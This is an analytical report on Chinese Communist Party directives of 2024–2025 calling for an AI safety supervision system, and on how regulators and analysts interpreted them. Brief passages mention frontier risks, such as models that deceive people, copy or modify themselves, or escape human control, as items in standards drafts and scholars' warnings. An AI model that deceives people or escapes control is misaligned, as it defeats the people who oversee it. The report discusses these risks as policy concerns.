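# Chinese Communist Party directives on an AI safety supervision system, 2024–2025, and what regulators made of them

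## How Party directives become AI rules in China

The Chinese Communist Party leads every organ of the state, from the ministries to the courts. Since July 2024, its leaders have issued several directives on artificial intelligence (AI) risks. That month, the Central Committee, which heads the Party and has about 200 full members, called for an "AI safety supervision system". In April 2025, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, told the Politburo, the Party's top 24 or so officials, that AI needs technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In October 2025, the Central Committee included AI governance in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's economic and social programme for 2026 to 2030.

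These texts leave it to regulators and standards committees, several levels further down, to specify what companies must test, whom they must notify and when they must hold back a model. The regulators' and committees' choices determine whether Chinese oversight covers more uses of AI, becomes stricter for the most capable models, does both or does neither.

### The institutions

The Central Committee meets in full session, or plenum, about once a year, and the Politburo acts for it between plenums. The third plenum of each five-year term traditionally sets economic and social policy. The July 2024 plenum adopted the Third Plenum Decision, the reform document with the clause on AI supervision.

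Two state bodies turn Party policy into government action. The State Council, under the premier, runs the ministries and can issue administrative regulations. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likens it to the US Cabinet. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, meets in full for about a week each March, and its Standing Committee passes most laws during the rest of the year. Any national AI law would have to pass through both the State Council and the NPC, but Sheehan (2023) points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that neither was involved in the country's first AI regulations.

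The rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, which also serves as the office of a Party commission. According to Sheehan, the CAC first brings an issue before the Central Committee or another top body. Once it has approval, it writes a draft, often with experts from think tanks that belong to other ministries. It then asks those ministries to sign the final text, which gives them a stake in the rule and adds their enforcement powers to its own. The usual partners are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology industry, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and sometimes the market regulator. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees research, wrote early principles on AI ethics but signed neither of the first two regulations. TC260, the national cybersecurity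 standards committee, then writes most of the technical standards on AI safety under CAC guidance.

The CAC took the lead largely because the first AI rules dealt with online content, and controlling that content is its core business. When its officials first met AI companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details". Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the agency could keep its position once regulation moved to autonomous vehicles, finance or frontier research.

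China's rules on recommendation algorithms show how a Party directive becomes binding regulation. In December 2020 the Central Committee published a five-year outline on the rule of law, the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC released a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and in September it joined eight other bodies in issuing general guidance. Four agencies signed the final regulation on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022, just under fifteen months after the outline. The corresponding rules on deepfakes came into force in January 2023, about twenty-five months after the outline.

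The idea of regulating algorithms predates the Central Committee's outline. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows the term "algorithmic recommendation" back through state media to a 2017 backlash against Toutiao, a news app that used software rather than editors to choose stories. Regulators had spent three years on stopgap measures and commissioned research by the time the outline appeared. In this case the Party's text endorsed work already under way and gave it priority.

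### What each kind of document can do

The political authority of a Chinese policy document does not determine its legal force. A plenum decision has the most political authority, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it, while a technical standard with almost no political authority can keep a product off the market. The table starts with the most authoritative Party texts and ends with non-binding guidance.

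| Document | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee, at a plenum | Sets tasks for Party and state bodies; not law |
| Study-session readout | State media, summarising Xi's remarks to the Politburo | Signals priorities to officials; creates no legal duty |
| Five-year plan | State Council drafts, NPC approves | Steers ministries and local governments; places few direct duties on companies |
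| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; outranks all regulations and rules |
| Departmental rule | CAC or a ministry, often several together | Binds companies, within the limits of higher law |
| Mandatory standard | State standards authorities, on a technical committee's draft | Companies must comply |
| Recommended standard | The same authorities and committees | Voluntary, unless a rule or an approval process relies on it |
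| Framework | TC260 or another expert body | Guidance only |

The State Council's administrative regulations rank between laws and departmental rules. Article 2 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English version, also treats departmental rules separately from laws and administrative regulations. This matters because a ministry or the CAC needs a basis in higher law before it can add to companies' obligations. Legislative plans list the bills that the NPC Standing Committee intends to take up. NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the legislature, describes these plans as somewhere between binding and advisory, though closer to binding.

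The Party's role in five-year plans is now set out in statute. On 12 March 2026 the NPC approved the 15th Five-Year Plan and a law on how such plans are made. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law formalises an existing sequence: the Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the NPC reviews and approves it. The Chinese text, presented alongside its three earlier drafts in Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), also gives the Party a role after the recommendations. Article 15 sends the finished draft back to the Party's central leadership before the NPC reviews it, and Article 21 requires the leadership's consent before the State Council can change a plan already under way. NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026) calls the law the first Chinese statute to assign detailed roles to Party documents and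 institutions. The recommendations the Central Committee adopted in October 2025 therefore carry more weight than their name suggests.

### Why a Party phrase binds officials

Officials cannot cite a plenum decision in court, but they still have good reason to act on it, partly because of the procedures for writing rules. Horsley (2018) explains in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* that the State Council's procedures require regulations and departmental rules to implement the Party's line, policies and decisions. (NPC Observer Monthly reported that the State Council put changes to its regulation-making procedures out for comment in mid-2025.) A CAC lawyer drafting an AI rule therefore has a formal duty to fit it to the Party's wording, although that wording has no legal effect on the companies concerned.

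The Party also works inside state bodies, through groups of leading members. The Party group of the NPC Standing Committee did not need a new law to start acting on the Third Plenum's Decision, and it met to study the document the day after the plenum. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that the group praised the Decision as a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to press ahead with the tasks it assigned, all of which had a 2029 deadline set by the Central Committee.

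Article 26 of the planning law requires ministries and local governments to keep their policies in line with the plan's directions for industry and regional development. Article 34 makes implementation of the plan an important reference in judging whether they have done their duty, so it can affect officials' careers. The NPC's spokesperson, Lou Qinjian, told reporters in March 2026 that legislative approval of the plan would turn the Party's propositions into "national will", in the words of CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm. Brookings' *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019) describes Xi's drive to write Party leadership into law and takes it as a sign that he values the legitimacy law confers.

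Party directives oblige officials to act but leave them wide latitude over how. A ministry told to build a "supervision system" might propose a statute, amend a departmental rule, commission a standard or publish guidelines, and might report any of these as progress, even though the easiest to produce place no duty on anyone.

Sheehan goes further and argues that edicts from the top did not create China's AI rules. In his account, Xi sets the general direction and acts as a backstop, while mid-level bureaucrats, academics, journalists and company policy staff supply the content. Xi has intervened in detail elsewhere, for instance in the crackdown on private tutoring and the cancelled share offering of the finance company Ant Group. The AI regulations lack the uncompromising style of those interventions, and Sheehan can trace many of their provisions to particular outsiders. For example, the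 technology company Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the title of the second regulation. His evidence is strong for the years he studied, 2017 to 2023, but it predates the directives of 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show whether those directives drove later rules.

### Why analysts compare the wording

Much of what outsiders know about the leadership's view of AI comes from Politburo study sessions. Under Xi, these have taken place roughly every six weeks, usually after a full Politburo meeting, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One or more outside experts lecture on a single subject, the members discuss it, and Xi speaks. Besides instruction, the sessions' uses include forging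 consensus at the top and sending signals to lower officials, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

State media publish a summary, called a readout, and a fuller text sometimes follows. For example, Xi addressed a study session on the digital economy on 18 October 2021, and the Party journal *Qiushi* printed what it called the "main part" of his speech in January 2022, according to the note to *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (Xi 2022). Until a fuller text appears, analysts have only the readout's few hundred words. Its drafters weigh each set phrase because officials across the country will repeat it.

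Analysts therefore compare texts with one another. They look at which phrases are new or have dropped out, how much space a topic gets, and what it is listed alongside. Listing AI among disasters, for example, suggests something different from listing it among industrial priorities. Sheehan uses how often a term appears in state-run newspapers as a rough gauge of the Party's interest in a subject.

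Careful readers can disagree about what the emphasis in a Party readout shows. When DigiChina's *Forum* asked specialists about the April 2025 readout, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, stressed that it devoted an entire paragraph to safety, which usually gets only a sentence or two in such documents. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed, given how much the technology had. Both observations are correct, but neither establishes what a regulator would do next.

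The baseline for such comparisons is the first study session on AI, held on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture. Xi's remarks, in DigiChina's translation, are almost entirely about development: basic research, industrial upgrading, talent, and keeping core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". One sentence near the end covers analysing and preventing the potential risks of AI to ensure that it is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xi then calls for laws, institutions and ethical principles.

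That three-part formula became standard. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judges from its context that for years it referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and had little to do with whether the systems behaved safely. The 2018 text supports his reading, since what it says about control mostly concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. The Politburo returned to the subject in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, with a brief mention of general AI. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalls the message of that period as a call to balance AI development with governance. The two best-known Politburo statements on AI risk before July 2024 were therefore only a sentence and a brief mention.

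### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", protection from accidents and failures, and "security", protection from enemies and threats. DigiChina translated the 2018 formula as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while an English report of the same session by the news site DBW (2018) had "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used the same Chinese word when he repeated the formula in April 2025, and CSET's translator chose "safety". Because the translations differ, someone comparing DigiChina's with CSET's might conclude that Beijing had moved from guarding against foreign threats to preventing accidents.

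*Anquan* has an even wider range of meanings in AI policy, where it can refer to a model that escapes human control, hackers who steal or corrupt a model, or a chatbot that produces politically forbidden text. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context does not make the meaning clear. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "AI safety supervision system" in the Third Plenum Decision which of these dangers the system is meant to address.

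### What regulators had built by mid-2024

By mid-2024 China had three binding sets of rules on AI services, all prompted by concern about online content. The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, apply to software that selects and ranks what people see. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" and let users switch off personalised recommendations. The deep synthesis provisions, in force from January 2023, require providers to label text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters, and to keep this material within political limits. The CAC approved these provisions five days before ChatGPT appeared but soon found them insufficient. In April 2023 it published a draft on generative AI that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model could meet. The final measures followed that July and were,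 by Sheehan's account, significantly less restrictive. All three sets of rules use the algorithm registry, a government database in which developers file information on how they train and deploy an algorithm and which datasets they use. Developers submit an *anquan* self-assessment with the filing, and Sheehan finds that its purpose was to stop content that is politically sensitive or infringes citizens' economic and social rights. Registration depends on an algorithm's capacity to sway public opinion or mobilise people, so it covers a popular news app's ranking software, however simple, but not a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory.

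### Broader, or focused on the frontier

Oversight becomes broader when it covers more uses of AI or more kinds of harm. It becomes frontier-focused when a model's capability triggers duties. For example, a developer must test whether a model could help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control if the model is powerful enough to make these risks plausible. Either change can happen without the other, though people often speak of "stricter" AI regulation as if the two went together.

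The regulation on recommendation algorithms shows that oversight can become broader without focusing more on frontier AI. It began as a measure on news feeds. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed couriers to travel at dangerous speeds, and there was an enormous public outcry. Within about a year regulators had added clauses protecting fair pay and adequate rest for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, along with a ban on unreasonable price discrimination. These additions extended Chinese oversight beyond content to labour and consumer harms, but they apply equally to state-of-the-art dispatch software and software that is ten years old. Conversely, a rule could require a handful of leading developers to test for biological weapons risk and leave every other use of AI as it was.

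A rule counts as frontier-focused only if it is triggered by a model's capabilities; mentioning large models or covering services with many users is not enough. A document's rank also affects whether developers have to follow it. If TC260 lists loss of control among the risks in a framework, it widens what Chinese officials and companies discuss, but developers can still ignore it without legal penalty. They would have to test for loss of control if the CAC made the test a condition of release.

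## The July 2024 Third Plenum Decision

The Third Plenum met from 15 to 18 July 2024, and Xinhua published its Decision on 21 July. The Decision's fifteen chapters and sixty numbered items cover subjects as varied as rural land, pensions and police staffing. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a digest for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise found four mentions of AI in about fifty pages and described the document as aspirational, with priorities but no specific targets.

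| Item | Chapter | What the Party undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | III, economic development | Improve policy and governance systems that promote AI and other strategic industries |
| 28 | VII, opening up | Build platforms for AI cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas development programme |
| 40 | X, culture | Improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI |
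| 51 | XIII, national security | Establish an AI safety supervision system |

Items 8 and 28 treat AI as an industry to promote, while Items 40 and 51, which are three chapters apart, deal with controlling it.

### Where the two clauses stand

Item 40 of the Decision comes under cyberspace governance, in the chapter on culture. In the official English version, the Communist Party of China (CPC) Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), the Party undertakes to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". A plan to manage news and online opinion together comes just before this, and the rule of law in cyberspace, the online environment and the protection of minors come just after. Item 38 covers responsibility for ideological work, and item 41 covers China's communication with foreign audiences.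 The English is milder than the Chinese in one place, where it has "media communication" for 新闻宣传 (news and propaganda), the term in the Chinese text reproduced in *Decision of the CPC Central Committee on Further Comprehensively Deepening Reform* (2024).

In this context, generative models matter because of the content they might produce for people. The CAC was already regulating that content under its July 2023 measures, and the drafters' verb, 完善 (improve), implies that a mechanism already existed.

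Item 51, on public safety, covers emergency command and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biological hazards. In its last sentence, the Party undertakes to strengthen the cybersecurity system and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The word "generative" does not appear, so the clause is not limited to chatbots and image generators.

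In item 51, the drafters wrote of establishing (建立) a system only for AI. For every other subject in the item, they wrote of improving, strengthening or raising something that China already had. They evidently did not regard the CAC's existing rules and registry as the system they wanted. Xi had reportedly told them to leave out measures that the central authorities were already implementing, although NPC Observer found that they did not always comply. The China Media Project, which analyses Chinese official media, traces the idea of the system to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a short statement of principles that Xi introduced.

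Item 51 lists AI alongside hazards that can injure many people at once, whether or not anyone intends harm. But food safety regulators watch a vast number of ordinary producers, while much biosafety work concerns a few dangerous organisms and the laboratories that handle them. Item 51 does not specify whether officials should base AI supervision on food safety, which would make it broad, or on biosafety, which would concentrate it on frontier models.

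The chapter opens with an instruction to officials to apply the holistic national security concept, Xi's doctrine that national security spans many fields and rests on political security, which means above all the Party's hold on power. An official trained in that doctrine could easily count politically dangerous output as an AI safety problem, even in an item about disasters and accidents.

### What the translations change

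A Beijing city government copy of the CPC Central Committee's English text credits the translation to the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature, so the wording is the Party's own. Others have translated 人工智能安全监管制度, the phrase in item 51, differently. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, offers "AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation, and the China Media Project uses the same words. The English title of an article on the clause by two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a leading state research institution, uses "security" instead of "safety" and "regulator" instead of "oversight": *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025).

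The choice of "oversight" over "regulation" in the official English translation is little evidence that the Party wanted AI companies watched but not given orders. The Chinese word, 监管 (*jianguan*), is the ordinary term for what a regulator does to an industry, and the translation renders it in several ways. The phrase used for AI, 监管制度, becomes a "system for its routine regulation" in the passage on internet platforms and "oversight institutions" in the one on social credit, the government's scheme for rating trustworthiness. Item 51, which contains the AI directive, also uses "monitoring" for the *jianguan* of biological hazards.

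The same caution applies to *anquan*, a single Chinese word that recurs throughout item 51 but is translated in several ways. The translators wrote "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs, "cybersecurity" for networks, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology. They could have used both safety and security for AI too, but they chose "safety" alone, which brings the clause close to the vocabulary of foreign debates about dangerous models.

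The word "regulator" may also lead English readers to imagine a new agency. 制度 (*zhidu*) means a system of rules and institutions, which a ministry could create without setting up an office. Zhang and Li propose that government lead and also draw on market and community governance.

The official English translation also uses the plural "systems". Chinese nouns do not distinguish singular from plural, so it is unclear from the original whether the Party wanted one national system or several, each run by a different ministry.

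### What the Central Committee left open

The supervision clause is half a sentence long. It specifies no risks, sets no threshold of size or capability, and assigns responsibility to no agency. Under item 60, departments and regions must designate a competent body for each reform, define its responsibilities, and set tasks and timelines. This left the choice of agency open, and Sheehan observed in August 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead AI governance. Item 51 gives little indication of which should lead, since it also covers disaster relief, drug safety and cybersecurity, which belong to different authorities.

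The Central Committee did not specify a legal form either. NPC Observer counted seven laws that the legislature will enact or amend under the Decision, including a finance law, an environmental code and a law to promote private business. None concerns AI, though in Item 33 the Committee also promises more legislation in "emerging" areas, which could include it. NPC Observer judged that for most of the reforms the legislature would either pass general provisions and let other bodies fill in the details, or leave the work to those bodies entirely. Shen Chunyao, who directs the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, said after the plenum that lawmakers could authorise trials first where practical experience was still insufficient.

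The Party set a deadline of 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, for every reform in the Decision, about 300 measures by Bit Wise's count. The AI clause has no earlier milestone and does not describe what a finished system would contain. The deadline may also be less firm than it looks, since NPC Observer expected even the seven named laws only to be passed or under deliberation by 2029. Item 60 adds some pressure by making major reforms subject to oversight and inspection, so the bodies that take on the task will have to report some progress.

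The Decision also does not say what the supervisors should do. Item 14, on science policy, calls for a system to monitor, warn of and respond to risks to the security of science and technology. Item 45 calls for monitoring, early warning, risk assessment, testing and emergency response for disease. The Decision applies neither set of measures to AI. Xi applied such language to AI in April 2025, and *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, then called the 2024 clause vague by comparison.

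### The official study materials

After a plenum, the Party issues books that explain the new text to its officials. Kwan Yee Ng summarised the AI entry in these official study materials in *AI Policy in China*, a talk she gave for Concordia AI later in 2024. The entry calls for forward-looking prevention and for keeping risks as small as possible. This goes further than the Decision, because officials could satisfy its call for a "supervision system" with a regime that investigates accidents after they happen. The entry also classes AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, along with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, which confirms that the clause's place in item 51 was deliberate.

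According to Ng, the entry also refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. The EU law covers a wide range of AI uses, from hiring to medical devices, whereas the first summit, held in Britain in November 2023, focused on frontier systems. Chinese officials could therefore find precedents in the list for either broad oversight or oversight focused on frontier systems.

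An official explainer that Sheehan read, which may be the same text, discusses more general risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". He found no explicit reference to the extreme risks that dominate Western discussion of frontier AI, such as a model escaping human control.

The materials' authority depends partly on who edited them. According to Ng, Xi co-edited them with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. The partial translation of *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, attributes that guide to teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Ng and CSIS are probably describing separate volumes. If so, the AI entry that Ng summarised comes from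 the one with the more senior editors.

Xi probably did not draft the entry on AI, but because his name is on the cover, no official can dismiss the text as one scholar's opinion. Party members study such books to learn how to apply a decision, but the books have only persuasive force and impose no duties on companies.

In the guide that CSIS translated, the Party speaks warmly of AI when safety is not the subject. The entry on productivity includes AI among the technologies behind a new industrial revolution and notes with approval that Chinese applications of it are spreading faster. The entry also warns against rushing in, but its concern is a bubble in which every region chases the same fashionable industries regardless of local conditions. Zhang and Li try to bring growth and safety together. They call the supervision system an inevitable choice for dealing with AI's risks and also an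 opening move that would remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth. Their journal published the article in a series on studying the plenum's message, so it shows how scholars could present regulation to a leadership that wanted both growth and safety.

### The 2024 debate over the meaning

Within days of publication, analysts outside China were arguing over whether the supervision clause showed that the leadership had begun to worry about frontier AI. Sheehan first responded in a social media thread, quoted by Bit Wise, that called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leaders and that they meant to act. Ng similarly described it as one of the strongest public signals to date, though neither claimed to know what action would follow.

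In his longer article that August, Sheehan argued mainly from where the Decision mentions AI. It comes after disasters, drug safety and biosecurity, so he inferred that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind. He was confident that they did not mean AI-generated content, because they dealt with generative AI elsewhere. He also cited a later opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. This is much closer to the foreign debate than anything in the Decision, but such an article carries far less authority than a plenum text.

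Sheehan could also point to warnings from Chinese scientists. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as wide as a person's. He and his co-authors argued that if such a system could keep improving itself, the result would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, co-wrote a paper that warned of human extinction. Sheehan thinks senior academics influence policy more in China than in the United States. Some of their language had also reached official texts, such as Xi's initiative of October 2023, which called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". This shows that the leadership had heard the warnings, which makes the frontier reading plausible, but it does not show that the drafters of item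 51 had them in mind.

On the rival reading, the clause extended the cybersecurity and content controls China already had. The best textual support for this is that AI supervision and the cybersecurity system appear in the same sentence, separated only by a comma. The China Media Project went further and treated the supervision system as serving item 40's aim of better managing generative AI. It looked for the details in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a cybersecurity committee, released seven weeks after the Decision. On the narrower question of how items 40 and 51 relate, the text better supports Sheehan's reading. The two clauses use different verbs and appear alongside different measures, and neither refers to the other.

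The continuity reading gets more support from an interview about the Decision's consequences for cyberspace, which Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, gave Xinhua on 12 August. According to *AI Safety in China #17*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, he named three kinds of misuse to prevent: leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property. He put the development of Chinese large models and computing power ahead of preventing these. All three are established concerns of the CAC, which was the agency most likely to write the rules. But his subject was cyberspace governance, the heading of item 40, so his list may not be good evidence of what item 51 meant. He also promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, neither of which is part of ordinary content control.

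TC260's drafts from 2024 show how unsettled official thinking was. In February, the committee published a technical document on generative AI services with five main categories of risk. It added that providers should pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no concrete tests for these. When the committee turned the document into a draft national standard in May, Ng found that it had left out the long-term risks. By the time the plenum met in July, the people who would work out the details had already considered frontier risks and omitted them from the more authoritative text.

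The two readings are easier to reconcile than the debate suggested. Ng pointed out that if regulators came to fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they could add that risk to the self-assessment developers already filed with the algorithm registry. An AI rule could therefore address frontier risks even if it comes from the CAC or resembles cybersecurity regulation.

Sheehan suggested watching institutions instead. The clause would come to mean what he thought it might if Beijing created or strengthened bodies devoted to frontier safety, or if regulators required developers to pass tests designed by such bodies. As of August 2024, the Chinese government had announced neither.

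## The April 2025 Politburo study session on AI

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, nine months after the Third Plenum, and Xinhua published the readout the next day. The subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, using the same word for supervision, 监管 (*jianguan*), as the Third Plenum's AI clause. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in July 2026 that the subject of the first session, in 2018, was the current state and trends of AI development, with no mention of supervision. It also noted that AI was the only frontier technology the Politburo had studied twice.

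A professor who lectured the Politburo in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, according to an anonymous analyst for ChinaTalk, who adds that lecturers may rehearse as many as three times. If officials kept to that timetable in 2025, they began planning around January, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek's models were attracting worldwide attention. The link to DeepSeek is a guess based on these dates, but it is consistent with Xi's visit, four days after the session, to a Shanghai incubator that houses many developers of large models.

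### What the readout covers

Xi's remarks fill six paragraphs. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese text beside an English translation, so readers can measure how much space each subject gets. The counts below exclude punctuation.

| Paragraph | Main subject | Chinese characters (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's strategic importance, China's progress and its weaknesses | 190 |
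| 2 | Basic research and self-reliance in chips and software | 110 |
| 3 | Application in industry, computing power and data | 125 |
| 4 | Policy support, education and talent | 125 |
| 5 | Risks and rules | 95 |
| 6 | International cooperation | 110 |

The risk paragraph is the shortest, at about an eighth of the remarks. Research, application and policy support together take up nearly half.

In the first paragraph, Xi credits the Party with a leap in China's AI strength, then admits weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. (CSET's translation omits the sentence about these weaknesses, so its readers learn that China must face "disparities" but not which ones.) Xi then asks officials to advance innovation, industry and applications and to improve the mechanisms for regulating AI, so that China keeps the initiative in development and governance.

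The second paragraph is about dependence on foreign technology. Xi wants China to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software and to build an AI hardware and software system that is 自主可控 (independent and controllable). He also wants scientists to use AI to change how they do research.

In the third paragraph, Xi names China's advantages: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many settings in which to apply AI, and a huge market. Companies are to lead in turning research into products. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* treats this as the first time the top leadership has explicitly endorsed a leading role for companies, in a country that has traditionally relied on universities and state institutes. The fourth paragraph lists ways to help: intellectual property rules, taxes, government procurement, access to public facilities,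 finance, and AI education at every stage of schooling.

In the last paragraph, Xi describes AI as a potential international public good, offers help to developing countries, and calls for an early agreement on global governance rules and standards. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #20*, found no earlier case of the Chinese government using the phrase "international public good" for AI.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traced Xi's "public good" phrase to a 2024 statement from Venice by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He took it as a sign that China was absorbing ideas from the global safety debate. ChinaTalk's analyst thought some influence plausible but pointed to two differences. The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when one country prevents a disaster, whereas Xi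 was talking about the benefits of AI itself. Xi also said "international" (国际), although Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), the official English version, has "global". The phrase is weak evidence of concern about safety, because the rest of Xi's paragraph is about building up other countries' technology and aligning countries' rules with one another.

### The paragraph on risk

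Xi begins the fifth paragraph by saying that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks and challenges. In the DigiChina forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that China's leaders had never before described AI's risks in this way.

Xi used different words for the opportunities and the risks of AI, though most translators render both as "unprecedented". The opportunities are 前所未有 (nothing like them has existed before), while the risks are 前所未遇 (nobody has encountered them before). Xinhua's translation, "risks and challenges not seen before", is closer to the Chinese. Xi was therefore stressing that the risks are unfamiliar. English readers may take "unprecedented" to mean that they are also enormous, which is more than the Chinese supports. But the drafters may only have wanted to avoid repeating a word.

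Xi next tells officials to grasp the "trends and laws" of AI development. The word translated as "laws", 规律, means the regular patterns in how something develops, not legislation. The instruction is standard Party language for understanding a subject before acting on it.

In the following clause, Xi asks for faster work on laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms, and ethical guidelines. Of these, only laws and regulations necessarily bind companies. Xi mentions technical standards by name only in the paragraph on international cooperation, though officials could reasonably count them among the "application norms". He sets no deadline, assigns the work to no agency, and does not ask for a single national AI law. Wagner and Zhou doubted that his call for speed would change much, since the standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

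Xi wants China to build a system for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. The three belong in that order because someone has to notice a problem and tell those who can act on it before it can be contained. *AI Safety in China #20* ranks this among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to that time.

The session's wording was new for AI at this level, but Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in a 2021 set of national ethics guidelines for AI and in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. The Third Plenum had also called for such measures in other fields. Xi extended the whole sequence to AI, and his verb, 构建 (build), implies that China did not yet have such a system.

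ChinaTalk's analyst saw a different parallel, between Xi's remarks and the documents of the China AI Safety and Development Association. A coalition of Chinese institutions had launched the association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its documents listed, among many other aims, setting early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor and one of the Chinese experts worried about such risks, had also lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. But Xi did not mention thresholds or catastrophes, and the overlap is limited to the words "early warning", which Chinese officials have long used for floods and epidemics.

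The first part of the formula, 技术监测, can mean either monitoring the technology or monitoring by technical means, and the difference affects what regulators might build. CSET and CSIS translated it as "technology monitoring", and Xinhua as "technical monitoring". Under the first reading, an agency would follow what new models can do, which is the basis of frontier-focused oversight. Under the second, it might scan networks and online services for harmful output, as the CAC already did.

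The paragraph on risk ends with the aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, a formula from 2018. Sheehan read the earlier phrase as referring to national security and sovereign control, but that reading fits the 2025 text less well. The text now covers dependence on foreign suppliers in a separate paragraph, which uses the longer term 自主可控 (independent and controllable). The risk paragraph uses only 可控 (controllable), directly after monitoring and emergency response. In that context, the word more naturally refers to whether people can control what AI systems do, although this could mean controlling a chatbot's political output as easily as controlling a model that resists its operators.

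Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the same phrase in an essay on national security in the Party journal *Qiushi*. He called for stronger risk assessment to keep technologies safe, reliable and controllable, and AI was the only technology he named in his paragraph on technological change. Concordia AI read his use of the phrase as a sign of concern about loss of control, but officials had been repeating it for years, so it is weak evidence of that.

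### The lecturer

Zheng Nanning, who gave the lecture, is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and was its president from 2003 to 2014. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. In 1986 he and his former supervisor founded an institute for AI and robotics that Geopolitechs describes as the first in China devoted to AI. He later started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. He has been a delegate to three Party congresses.

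Several analysts took the choice of Zheng as a clue to the leadership's interests. Helen Toner of CSET called him an "old-school machine learning researcher" from outside the booming areas, and thought his selection was another sign that the Politburo had no special interest in recent developments such as language models. Concordia AI drew a milder conclusion from the fact that Zheng had rarely discussed large models in public. It thought his selection suggested that the leaders were concerned with AI in general, not only with the most capable general-purpose systems.

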